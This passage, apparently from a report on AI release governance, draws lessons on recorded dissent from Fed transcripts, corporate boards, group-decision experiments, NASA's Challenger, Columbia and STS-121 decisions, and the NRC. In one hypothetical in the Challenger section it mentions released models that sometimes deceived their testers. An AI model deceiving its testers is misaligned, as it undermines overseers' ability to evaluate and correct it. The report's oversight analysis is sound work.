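### The tapes that became transcripts

The Federal Reserve sets US interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee. The committee has 19 members when every seat is full: seven governors, one of whom is the chair, and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All take part in the discussion, but only 12 can vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought the staff then erased the tapes and kept nothing.

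In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Fed chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later to publish new ones after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could now test his warning by comparing transcripts from years when members believed they were speaking privately with those from years when they knew their words would be published.

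Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the Fed's rate-setting meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, the other members would respond, and then the committee would vote. They recorded whether each member disagreed with the proposal aloud and whether that member then voted against it. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud, even after allowing for the state of the economy, but their votes did not change. This is what we would expect if publicity caused the silence, because the Fed had published votes all along and only the discussion was newly exposed. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour.

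Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harm from publishing transcripts. A member who knows that outsiders will one day read what was said may conform to avoid looking foolish, or may prepare better to look competent. The researchers trained a topic model on the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings Greenspan chaired. The model groups words that tend to occur together, so it can estimate how much of a speech concerns, say, inflation or economic data.

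Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience in the same meetings, because changes in the economy and the arrival of new members could distort a simple comparison of the years before and after 1993. If publicity works through reputation, newcomers should react more than members with 20 more years at the Fed, who have mostly established theirs. The study also analyzed two stages of each meeting separately. Members came to the discussion of the economy with prepared remarks, and Greenspan said little. In the debate on interest rates, he spoke first and the others had to react.

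| Extra change among newcomers after 1993 | Prepared remarks on the economy | Debate on interest rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers quoted | 48% more | 78% more |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

The percentages compare newcomers with members who had 20 more years of experience, as a share of the average before 1993. Newcomers did more homework and raised more subjects when they could prepare, but took less part in the debate once Greenspan, the chair, had given his view. Their language in that debate also became less like that of members who disagreed with him. A test using a false date for the change, 1990, found almost none of these effects, so they probably did not just continue an earlier trend.

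The evidence that publicity increased conformity is weaker than it first looks. When Hansen and colleagues applied their own method to Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, they found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning, such as words used to offer evidence or causes, in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of these sentences rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after. But the rise began when Greenspan became chair in 1987, and after controlling for who was chair, Gardner and Woolley found that publication made no significant difference.

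To test whether better preparation made up for the lost debate, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics a member raised turned up later in what others said. By this measure, newcomers gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan, so the researchers conclude that the benefit was probably at least as large as the harm. But members can influence what others discuss without improving decisions on interest rates. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. It estimates how members' concern for their reputations affected their choices, and finds that the benefit of wanting to look competent and unbiased outweighed the harm from conformity. That result depends on its model of what members want. Together, the studies suggest that delayed publication affects how members speak more than it harms their decisions.

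### Public votes and private disagreement

Published votes don't always show how much members disagree. Meade found in *The FOMC* that committee members officially dissented 7.5% of the time under Greenspan but disagreed about short-term interest rates in discussion about 30% of the time. At the Bank of England, the official dissent rate averaged 17% in the years after mid-1998. Both banks published each member's vote, so publicity can't explain the difference in their dissent rates.

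The standing of the person in charge can probably discourage dissent. The Bank of England expects each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee to answer for their own vote, and the governor can be outvoted, as Mervyn King was in August 2005 when he opposed an interest rate cut that passed by 5 votes to 4. At the Fed, the chair's preference passes almost unchanged into the final decision. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) reports this from several decades of transcripts. It also reports that members who dissented had less influence over later decisions, even after allowing for the arguments they made. Members who want to influence later decisions therefore have a reason not to dissent.

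Some of the disagreement may move elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials negotiate awkward differences outside the meeting. His figures imply that the governors dissented 204 times between 1957 and 1993, but only four times in the next 20 years. The regional presidents dissented 72 times in those 20 years. Governors can serve longer terms than presidents (14 years rather than five), but they work in the same buildings as the chair. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The presidents work in other cities, for banks with their own boards.

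Open dissent can also affect markets. Madeira and Madeira (2018), in *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets*, found that share prices rose after the Fed announced a unanimous vote and fell after it announced a dissent. Dissenters usually wanted higher interest rates, which investors dislike, so the fall doesn't show that investors had lost confidence in the committee. At a listed AI company, a published objection could affect the company's share price, and colleagues who hold shares would know who had objected.

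Courts and central banks provide little evidence that dissent makes decisions unworkable. American officials enforce rulings decided by one vote, and the Bank of England's rate applies whether or not the committee was split. An AI company has even less need to look united than a court, which relies on the losing side to obey. Customers who learn that two reviewers objected to a model can use it more carefully, as doctors did with aducanumab.

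### What a company can copy

Hansen and colleagues write that the Fed committee under Greenspan worked rather like an advisory body with a single decision-maker. That makes it a closer match for a signatory and five reviewers than any court. But even the most junior Fed president had a vote for part of the time, and Greenspan couldn't dismiss a colleague for using it. Company reviewers are employees who advise but have no vote, no fixed term and usually no separate employer, so a company should probably expect more silence than the Fed studies found among newcomers.

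Reviewers also have less bargaining power than judges. A judge who threatens to dissent can sometimes win a concession, because colleagues would rather narrow the ruling than write a long reply. A reviewer who only advises has no such power unless the rules provide it. Requiring the signatory to answer every dissent in writing gives reviewers a little, since the signatory may find it easier to accept a request for identity checks, for example, than to explain to the board why they were unnecessary.

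The evidence favours keeping signed, written positions and leaving the discussion around them off the record. Publicity improved the remarks that Fed members prepared in advance and did most harm in the live debate. The Bank of England made a similar distinction after Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practice in 2014. After eight years, it publishes transcripts of the meetings where members settle policy, but not of their earlier discussions. According to Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade expects Warsh to want more open debate at the Fed as well.

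A company should therefore let reviewers and the signatory discuss half-formed ideas without a transcript, but only after the reviewers have handed in their statements. Until then, the signatory should not tell any reviewer what the decision is likely to be, whether in a meeting or a private visit. Greenspan's habit of speaking first is the easiest part of the Fed's practice for a company to avoid.

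The board should still see everything at signing. The research supports a long delay before the public sees the full signed text. Fed members knew that publication was five years away, so the studies can't show that reviewers would stay candid with a delay of only one year. A company could publish the number of objections on launch day, as central banks publish votes, and hold back the names and reasons. With only five reviewers, colleagues would soon guess who had objected, so the company should delay publishing even the number if the board can't protect the reviewers' jobs.

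## Do people object on the record at all? Company boards and small groups

Company directors seem to object even less often than Fed policymakers did under Greenspan, although they have legal reasons to put disagreement on record. This matters for AI releases because the six rules depend on directors to act on the file, and because most files will contain no dissents if reviewers behave as directors do.

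### How the law treats a silent director

In many US states, a director who attends a meeting and says nothing counts as having agreed to what the board decides. The rule comes from section 8.24 of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association wrote for states to adopt. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken*, directors can avoid being counted as agreeing by objecting at the start to holding the meeting, having their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or giving written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. Anyone who votes in favour loses the right to dissent. The Massachusetts Legislature has enacted nearly the same wording.

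This presumption stops directors from waiting to see how a decision turns out before revealing what they thought of it. But it also assigns an opinion to people who may not have formed one. The six rules avoid this problem by requiring every reviewer to state a position.

Delaware law, which applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, protects dissenters in a narrower set of cases. If directors wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend or share buyback, each can be liable for the full amount for six years. Under section 174 of the Delaware Code, a director who voted against the payment or missed the meeting may escape liability by promptly having a dissent entered in the minutes. The section doesn't cover the release of a dangerous product, though a director who opposed a release would still want the minutes to show it as evidence of good faith. These rules apply only to directors, so they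 wouldn't protect the head of cybersecurity testing.

Under the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), listed companies should minute directors' concerns about the board or the management when the board can't resolve them. A non-executive director who resigns with such concerns should give the chair a written statement for the other directors. A company can depart from either provision if it explains why.

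A minuted dissent is usually short, typically written by the company secretary, and may record little more than who voted no. In a minority report, the dissenters set out the evidence as they see it and what they would do instead. Legislative committees and public inquiries often publish such reports, but company boards rarely do. The recorded dissent in the six rules is closer to a minority report, because the objector writes it, nobody else can edit it, and it can propose an alternative such as a six-week delay.

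### Directors who leave instead

A US public company must tell investors on Form 8-K within four business days when a director resigns. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knew of it, Item 5.02 of the form also requires the company to briefly describe the disagreement and give the director a copy of the disclosure. If the director sends a letter in response, the company must file it within two business days. Anthropic has had to follow this rule since it went public. The rule would apply to a director who resigned over a release, but not to a safety researcher who did the same.

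Hewlett-Packard broke the rule in 2006, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007). That May, the board discussed a director whom investigators had identified as the source of a leak to the press. Another director, Thomas Perkins, argued that the chair should have handled the matter privately. When the board voted to ask the identified director to resign, Perkins resigned and walked out. The minutes noted his "strong objections to the process". Four days later the company reported his departure without mentioning any disagreement, because its lawyers had concluded that he disagreed only with the chair and not with the company.

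Investors learned more in September, after Perkins and SEC staff had started asking questions. Perkins's dissent had been on file all along, but investors learned of it only because he kept pressing. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rule again but did not fine it (Parloff 2007, *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe*).

Companies rarely report such disagreements. Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* examined 3,825 departures of directors and senior executives from S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. The companies attributed only four, about 0.1%, to a disagreement. Two of the four were group resignations, so 12 directors were involved. The share among directors alone is somewhat higher, because the total includes executives, for whom the disclosure rules differ. An earlier study cited there found 1.6% for 2004 to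 2012. Many of the other departing directors presumably just retired.

Some directors have disagreed and left quietly. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company announced only that he would not stand for re-election. News reports later described his objections to its spending on the metaverse. Eckstein and Granov suggest that directors keep quiet because they don't want to hurt colleagues, they may be sued, and other boards avoid troublemakers. Three directors of Puda Coal resigned after learning that the chairman had apparently taken most of the company's assets, which left him as the only director. In 2013, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss shareholders' claims against the three who had resigned.

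### How often directors vote no

Boards rarely let outsiders read their minutes, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake (*What do boards really do?*). The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and include what each person said.

In 3.3% of cases, the board's vote was not unanimous. In 2.5%, the board's decision departed wholly or partly from the chief executive's proposal. Management presented a single option 99% of the time, so boards rarely had alternatives to choose from.

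The votes hide some of the disagreement. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that each thought its chief executive's budget was much too high. One board insisted on cuts. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence, so the vote didn't show that the directors had objected.

In 63% of meetings, though, the boards asked for more information, took some initiative of their own, or declined to follow the chief executive fully. At least two of the four chief executives who left, or were leaving, that year had been pushed out by their boards, although their departures would have looked voluntary to an outsider. An AI company's board is therefore more likely to respond to a dissent by asking questions than by reversing the release. Those questions can come too late, because the board receives the file only when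 the signatory signs. A few days between signing and launch would give directors time to ask them.

These were mostly state-owned companies whose directors the government appointed, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that directors of large American companies have described similar behaviour in interviews.

### What happens to directors who object

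China has required listed companies to disclose dissenting votes by independent directors, with names and reasons, since 2004. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found 859 proposals that drew such a dissent between 2004 and 2012. A survey they cite implies that an average board considered about 27 proposals a year, and China had roughly 1,800 listed companies in a typical year of that period. On those figures, about one proposal in 500 drew a disclosed dissent.

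The dissents rarely stopped a proposal, but outsiders paid attention to them. Share prices fell by an average of 2.6%, banks became less willing to lend, and regulators took more enforcement action.

Directors dissented more when they had less to fear from management. They could serve at most two three-year terms, and first-term directors, who still needed reappointment, objected less often than second-term colleagues on the same board. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found a similar pattern in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016), also using Chinese data. Dissent tended to come in the last 60 days before the director or the board's chair left, and after the director's ties to the chair had broken down. By then, the director risks less by objecting, but it may also be too late to change much.

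The studies differ on how dissent affects a director's career. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with other directors on the same board and found that the dissenters later gained more seats at other companies and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to drop out of the market for directors altogether. *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) reports that directors who said no tended to lose directorships and got no long-term reward. The results may differ partly because Jiang and colleagues used individual votes, while the other two studies used formal opinions, which the independent directors on a board issue jointly.

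Fear of penalties can also lead people to object. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese independent directors voted against management more often after a regulator penalised someone in their board network for negligence. This supports asking reviewers who sign a statement of no objection what they checked, provided any penalty is for failing to check, not for a bad outcome.

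### When nobody knows enough to object

A group can also miss a danger when everyone in it is honest and unafraid. Suppose three reviewers have all read the same two reassuring test results, and each has also read a worrying one that the others haven't seen. Each knows of two reasons to release the model and one reason not to, so each writes "no objection", even though together they have three reasons against release and two in favour.

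In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose between three candidates for student president. When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did. Members could have pooled what they knew, but they mostly discussed information they all had. Psychologists call information divided this way a hidden profile. A 2012 review of 65 such studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

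In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates, and divided the information so that a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did much better, even when every member initially preferred a wrong candidate, and better still when one member had favoured the right candidate from the start. Disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the information more thoroughly.

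A mistaken dissent can therefore still improve a decision, a benefit that the forecasting scores described earlier would not measure. If the head of cybersecurity testing wrongly predicts break-ins, but the argument leads a colleague to mention an alarming result about deleted files, the dissent was worth writing. However, the participants had no boss in the room and no launch date, and they could work out the correct answer from the papers, while release decisions often depend on facts that nobody has yet.

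### Real and assigned dissent

If disagreement helps, a company could assign someone to disagree, as OpenAI's guidelines do for training runs. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others included someone assigned to play devil's advocate. In one version, the group knew that the devil's advocate actually held the view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In a related experiment the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

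Both experiments measured people's ideas, not whether a group reached the right decision, and they don't show that an assigned critic is useless. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than when people received only an expert's recommendation. If possible, an AI company should give the critic's job to somebody who already has doubts about the model. Otherwise, an assigned critic is still better than none, but the company should note in the file that it assigned the objection.

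### Getting views on paper before the discussion

An experiment also supports the remedy suggested by the FDA's simultaneous votes, which is to have reviewers write down their views before seeing anyone else's. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had participants judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Those who had already written down their own answer went along with the others far less often, even if they knew they would throw the paper away.

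One drawback of this remedy is that a reviewer who writes alone has no ally, and might have objected if they had known that a colleague was going to. In Solomon Asch's earlier experiments with the same kind of exercise, a single ally who gave the right answer cut the majority's influence to about a quarter. This is another reason to let reviewers add a second statement after reading the others'.

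The second drawback is that people who know each other's conclusions pay less attention to each other's evidence. In Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), participants who learned at the outset what the others preferred studied the information less carefully, which made them less likely to solve a hidden profile.

An AI company can deal with this by dividing each statement into two parts. Every reviewer would first describe the strongest evidence against release they know of, including any results only their team has seen, and then write their verdict. The company would collect both parts at once, but circulate only the evidence and keep the verdicts sealed until the reviewers had discussed it. In the hidden profile example, the reviewers would then see all three worrying results even though nobody had objected.

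The signatory should stay out of that discussion. In the Israeli study, the chief executive attended nearly every board and committee meeting, which probably made it harder to criticise the budget. Under the FRC code, the chair should hold meetings with non-executive directors without the executives present, and an AI company's board could do the same with its reviewers.

### How to read an empty file

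A file with no dissents may mean that the reviewers agreed, that they were afraid to object, or that each held only one piece of the evidence. Fear alone can change how strongly an empty file indicates that a model is safe. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that one model in 20 is unsafe and that each of five reviewers, judging independently, privately wants to object to 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. In the first row below, they record every objection, and in the second, career worries lead them to record only one in five.

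| | Unsafe models with an empty file | All models with an empty file | Chance that a model with an empty file is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers write every objection | 0.2% | 56% | 0.02% |
| Reviewers write one objection in five | 47% | 88% | 2.7% |

An empty dissent file is very reassuring if reviewers are candid, but if they are afraid to object, it lowers the estimated risk only from 5% to 2.7%, so the board learns very little. Even a candid group's empty file would be less reassuring than the table suggests if the reviewers shared the same mistakes.

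The board can't tell from one empty file whether its reviewers are candid, but many empty files over a series of releases would be some evidence that they aren't. If the reviewers were candid, at least 17 empty files in 20 releases would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the board knows how often candid reviewers would object, and 20 releases could take years.

An anonymous poll would be quicker. Five reviewers are too few to stay anonymous, but the teams that tested the model and built its safeguards may include 60 people. Before the signatory signs, someone who reports to the board could ask all 60 whether they would release the model now. If 20 of them would wait and the file contains no dissents, the directors should talk to the reviewers before the launch.

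In the Chinese evidence, people objected more freely when they were about to leave, so the board could also ask all departing reviewers whether they had ever withheld an objection. Their answers would come too late for the release in question, but the board could use them to judge the next file that contains no dissents.

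## Can one decider and recorded objections work under launch pressure? NASA and nuclear regulation

A space shuttle launch resembled a model release more closely than a board vote does. NASA set the date weeks ahead, engineers certified that each part was ready, and a senior official gave the final approval while contractors, politicians and reporters waited. NASA lost two crews after the people in charge either did not hear engineers' concerns or were not persuaded by them, and then changed how it handled objections.

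### The night before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them.

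Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

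Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager present then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove its boosters were ready, but that night the company ended up trying to prove they would fail and was unable to do so.

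Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for the boosters, read the new recommendation over the phone. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, and Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay because of the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. The NASA managers with him said they would pass on his concerns. They telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and discussed the seas and the ice but not the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, who headed the launch chain, learned before the launch that Thiokol had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

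### A signature without the objection

NASA already had contractors and project managers certify each part of the shuttle in writing before every flight. Kilminster had signed for the boosters on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings. His second signature made matters worse because it gave Marshall's director, William Lucas, a reason not to pass on objections from Thiokol. Lucas heard at five in the morning that some people there had opposed the launch. When the commission asked why he had not told Moore or Aldrich, he said he had seen a document signed by Kilminster.

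McDonald's refusal, by contrast, does not appear in the paperwork. Mulloy testified that he didn't know anyone had asked McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster normally signed such documents. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that his boss had not overruled him. He had declined to sign because he thought the engineers who knew the problem best should make the decision, and he had felt "absolutely positive" that his concerns would reach the top. An AI company should therefore file a refusal to sign as a dissent, and send the objector proof that the board has received it.

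Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich about the dispute because it was a matter for his own level of management and had been resolved there. The six rules would not have left it to him to decide whether to tell Aldrich.

The commission also examined a second warning, from Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe with so much ice on the pad. A Rockwell executive later testified that the company had meant the launch was unsafe. Aldrich had taken the statement as a reservation about a small extra risk, and the commission agreed that the advice was ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange is a good reason to make every reviewer choose between a dissent and a statement of no objection.

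Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission about the engineers' opposition. According to KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), the company relented after a congressman introduced a resolution that threatened its future NASA contracts. It then promoted McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. Few employees who object to the release of an AI model could count on similar help from Congress.

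The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Its evidence included testimony from officials who said they would have stopped the flight, but they testified after seven people had died, when hardly anyone would have said otherwise.

### How damage came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, whereas the commission had described a failure of communication in which managers under pressure kept bad news from their superiors. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after flights, analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the next case look more ordinary, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. When Thiokol's engineers objected the night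 before the launch, they were arguing against a conclusion they had helped to establish, and they lacked the numbers NASA expected.

Much of the commission's own evidence fits her account. In July 1985, NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project had stopped reporting the damage as an anomaly, so it no longer appeared in the records Aldrich reviewed. Boisjoly's main chart that night came from an earlier presentation on why the shuttle could keep flying. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger from cold, he couldn't.

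Vaughan's explanation makes it less certain that a phone call to Moore would have saved the crew, since he might have accepted the same reasoning as Mulloy. It also suggests that collecting dissents on one release is not enough. If a company has already released three models that sometimes deceived their testers, reviewers of the fourth may no longer think the behaviour is worth objecting to. The release file should therefore list every safety limit the company has waived or loosened since its first model, with the name of the person who approved each change.

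### Columbia, and the process NASA adopted

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. NASA engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

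The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had begun to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, to control safety requirements and any waivers.

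NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who are responsible for guiding objections through a process called "Formal Dissent" ("Dissenting Opinion" until 2020). NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges is not in NASA's best interests, and that is important enough for higher management to review promptly.

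Under NASA's project rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a dissent. A dissenter first tells the decision-maker that the objection is formal. The two sides then normally write a joint memo with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a representative of each view approves the memo before it goes to the next level of management. The manager there decides and puts the decision in writing. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* adds that the dissenter receives a copy, the decision becomes part of the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal one level at a time, up to the administrator.

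A joint memo saves the decision-maker from working out which facts are in dispute, but it also gives the other side some control over how the objection is worded. An AI company could have both sides agree on a page of facts, then attach the dissent unaltered.

NASA's process depends on people coming forward, which Rocha didn't do, and it hasn't removed the fear of speaking up. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees called their letter opposing White House plans for the agency a "formal dissent". They described a culture of fear, according to FLYING, an aviation magazine. But their complaint was mainly about policy, which technical authorities have no power to settle.

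### "No-go" on the certificate

In July 2005, on the first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, a one-pound piece of foam came off Discovery's tank. NASA removed the part of the insulation that had failed, but engineers disagreed about the ice-frost ramps, 37 foam-covered brackets that held pipes and cables to the outside of the tank. In April 2006, SpaceNews reports, NASA administrator Michael Griffin settled the argument by announcing that the next flight, STS-121, would go ahead with the ramps unchanged while engineers looked for a better design.

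The argument reopened at the flight readiness review, a two-day meeting that ended on 17 June. Marshall's engineers predicted that foam would come off the ramps four times during the flight. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that the formal assessment rated the risk "probable/catastrophic" and that the dissent extended to staff at three NASA centres. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

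Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted "no-go". Both wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first, and they recorded on the Certificate of Flight Readiness that they did not concur with the launch. O'Connor said he voted this way partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

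Griffin decided to fly. Harwood (2006) reports in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that Griffin rejected the "probable/catastrophic" rating. He accepted that foam might damage the shuttle but did not expect it to kill the crew. He explained in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* that foam would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could repair the damage or shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He also worried that waiting would increase schedule pressure later, because it would leave too little time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. He said he would move to end the programme if NASA lost another shuttle.

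O'Connor and Scolese did not take the matter further. They too thought the foam endangered the shuttle but not the crew. Scolese called sheltering on the station undesirable but viable, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. Both were satisfied that Griffin had heard them. They also had nobody left to appeal to at NASA, so they would have had to approach the White House or Congress.

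Two days after the review, the two people who had voted against the launch issued a joint statement. Harwood reports that they did not oppose the launch in the statement. A person can consistently think a launch is a mistake and accept the authority of whoever orders it. But anyone who read only the statement could have missed how strongly they had objected, which is a good reason to keep the original vote on file.

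Discovery lifted off on 4 July, after bad weather had delayed it, and landed safely on 17 July.

Griffin, unlike Moore in 1986, knew about the objections. He also had to answer them in public. SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) shows that he and three managers took reporters' questions on the afternoon the review ended, two weeks before the planned launch. Neither dissenter's career seems to have suffered. O'Connor kept his job for years, and Scolese served as NASA's acting administrator in 2009. So a single decider can hear and overrule formal objections without harming the objectors' careers, even close to a launch date.

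There is much less evidence that the objections influenced the decision. Griffin had announced his view two months before the vote, and research on accountability suggests that people who have already committed to a position mostly defend it. The disagreement was also unusually easy to accept, because both sides believed the crew had a refuge. An AI company has a partial equivalent only while the model stays on its own servers, so an objector who accepted a release on those terms might reasonably fight publishing the weights.

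### What a safe landing proves

The safe landing is only weak evidence that Griffin was right and the dissenting advisers were too cautious, because the flight would probably have ended safely even if the dissenters were right. Suppose, using invented figures, that Griffin put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 100 and the dissenters put it at 1 in 10. The flight would end safely 99% of the time if Griffin was right and 90% of the time if the dissenters were. Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible before the flight should, after the landing, think it only 52% likely that Griffin's was correct.

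Raising that figure to 95% would take 31 safe flights in a row. The shuttle fleet flew only 21 missions from STS-121 until its retirement in 2011, and NASA redesigned the ramps during that time.

Mulloy had relied on the same weak kind of evidence in 1986, when he cited 24 successful launches. An AI company will be tempted to do the same after several releases that alarmed its reviewers but caused no disaster. A board can learn more by checking whether the signatory's reasons held up. For STS-121, that would have meant asking how much foam came off the ramps, how large the pieces were, and whether a rescue shuttle could have launched in time. NASA could investigate these questions whether or not the flight ended well.

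### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Griffin's two dissenters were among the most senior people at NASA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets any employee formally object. Someone who disagrees with a draft under review can refuse to concur and explain why. Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion".

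A panel of at least three people, one of them chosen by the employee, then reviews the objection. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal that decision to the NRC's top staff official. The agency publishes some of the files, such as *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*, which is about record-keeping in one of its regions.

Few people use the programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which one had been withdrawn and 24 had led to decisions. The NRC had nearly 4,000 employees at the time. Staff now file differing professional opinions or refuse to concur about ten times a year or less in total, although the agency makes thousands of decisions.

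The 2014 figures don't show how many of the 24 decisions favoured the objector. Harrison's (2018) internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the two routes. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but couldn't be used to check the others. Many interviewees thought the NRC should keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is a decent reason for a public agency to have such a programme, but an AI company's board should expect recorded dissents to do more than give staff a hearing.

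Reviewers can agree with much of an objection without the decision changing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, describes such a case in *NRC's Decision Making*. In 2017, NRC staff challenged the agency's approval of requests from a nuclear plant's owner. A panel supported several of their points, but the director responsible upheld the approval. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of federal dissent channels by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public examples of a dissent that led to change.

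These channels may still do some good when nobody files a formal objection. Harrison points out that NRC staff settle many disagreements before anyone files a form, and that the agency cannot measure how many. A manager who knows that an engineer could file an objection has a reason to listen earlier.

### What happened to the people who objected

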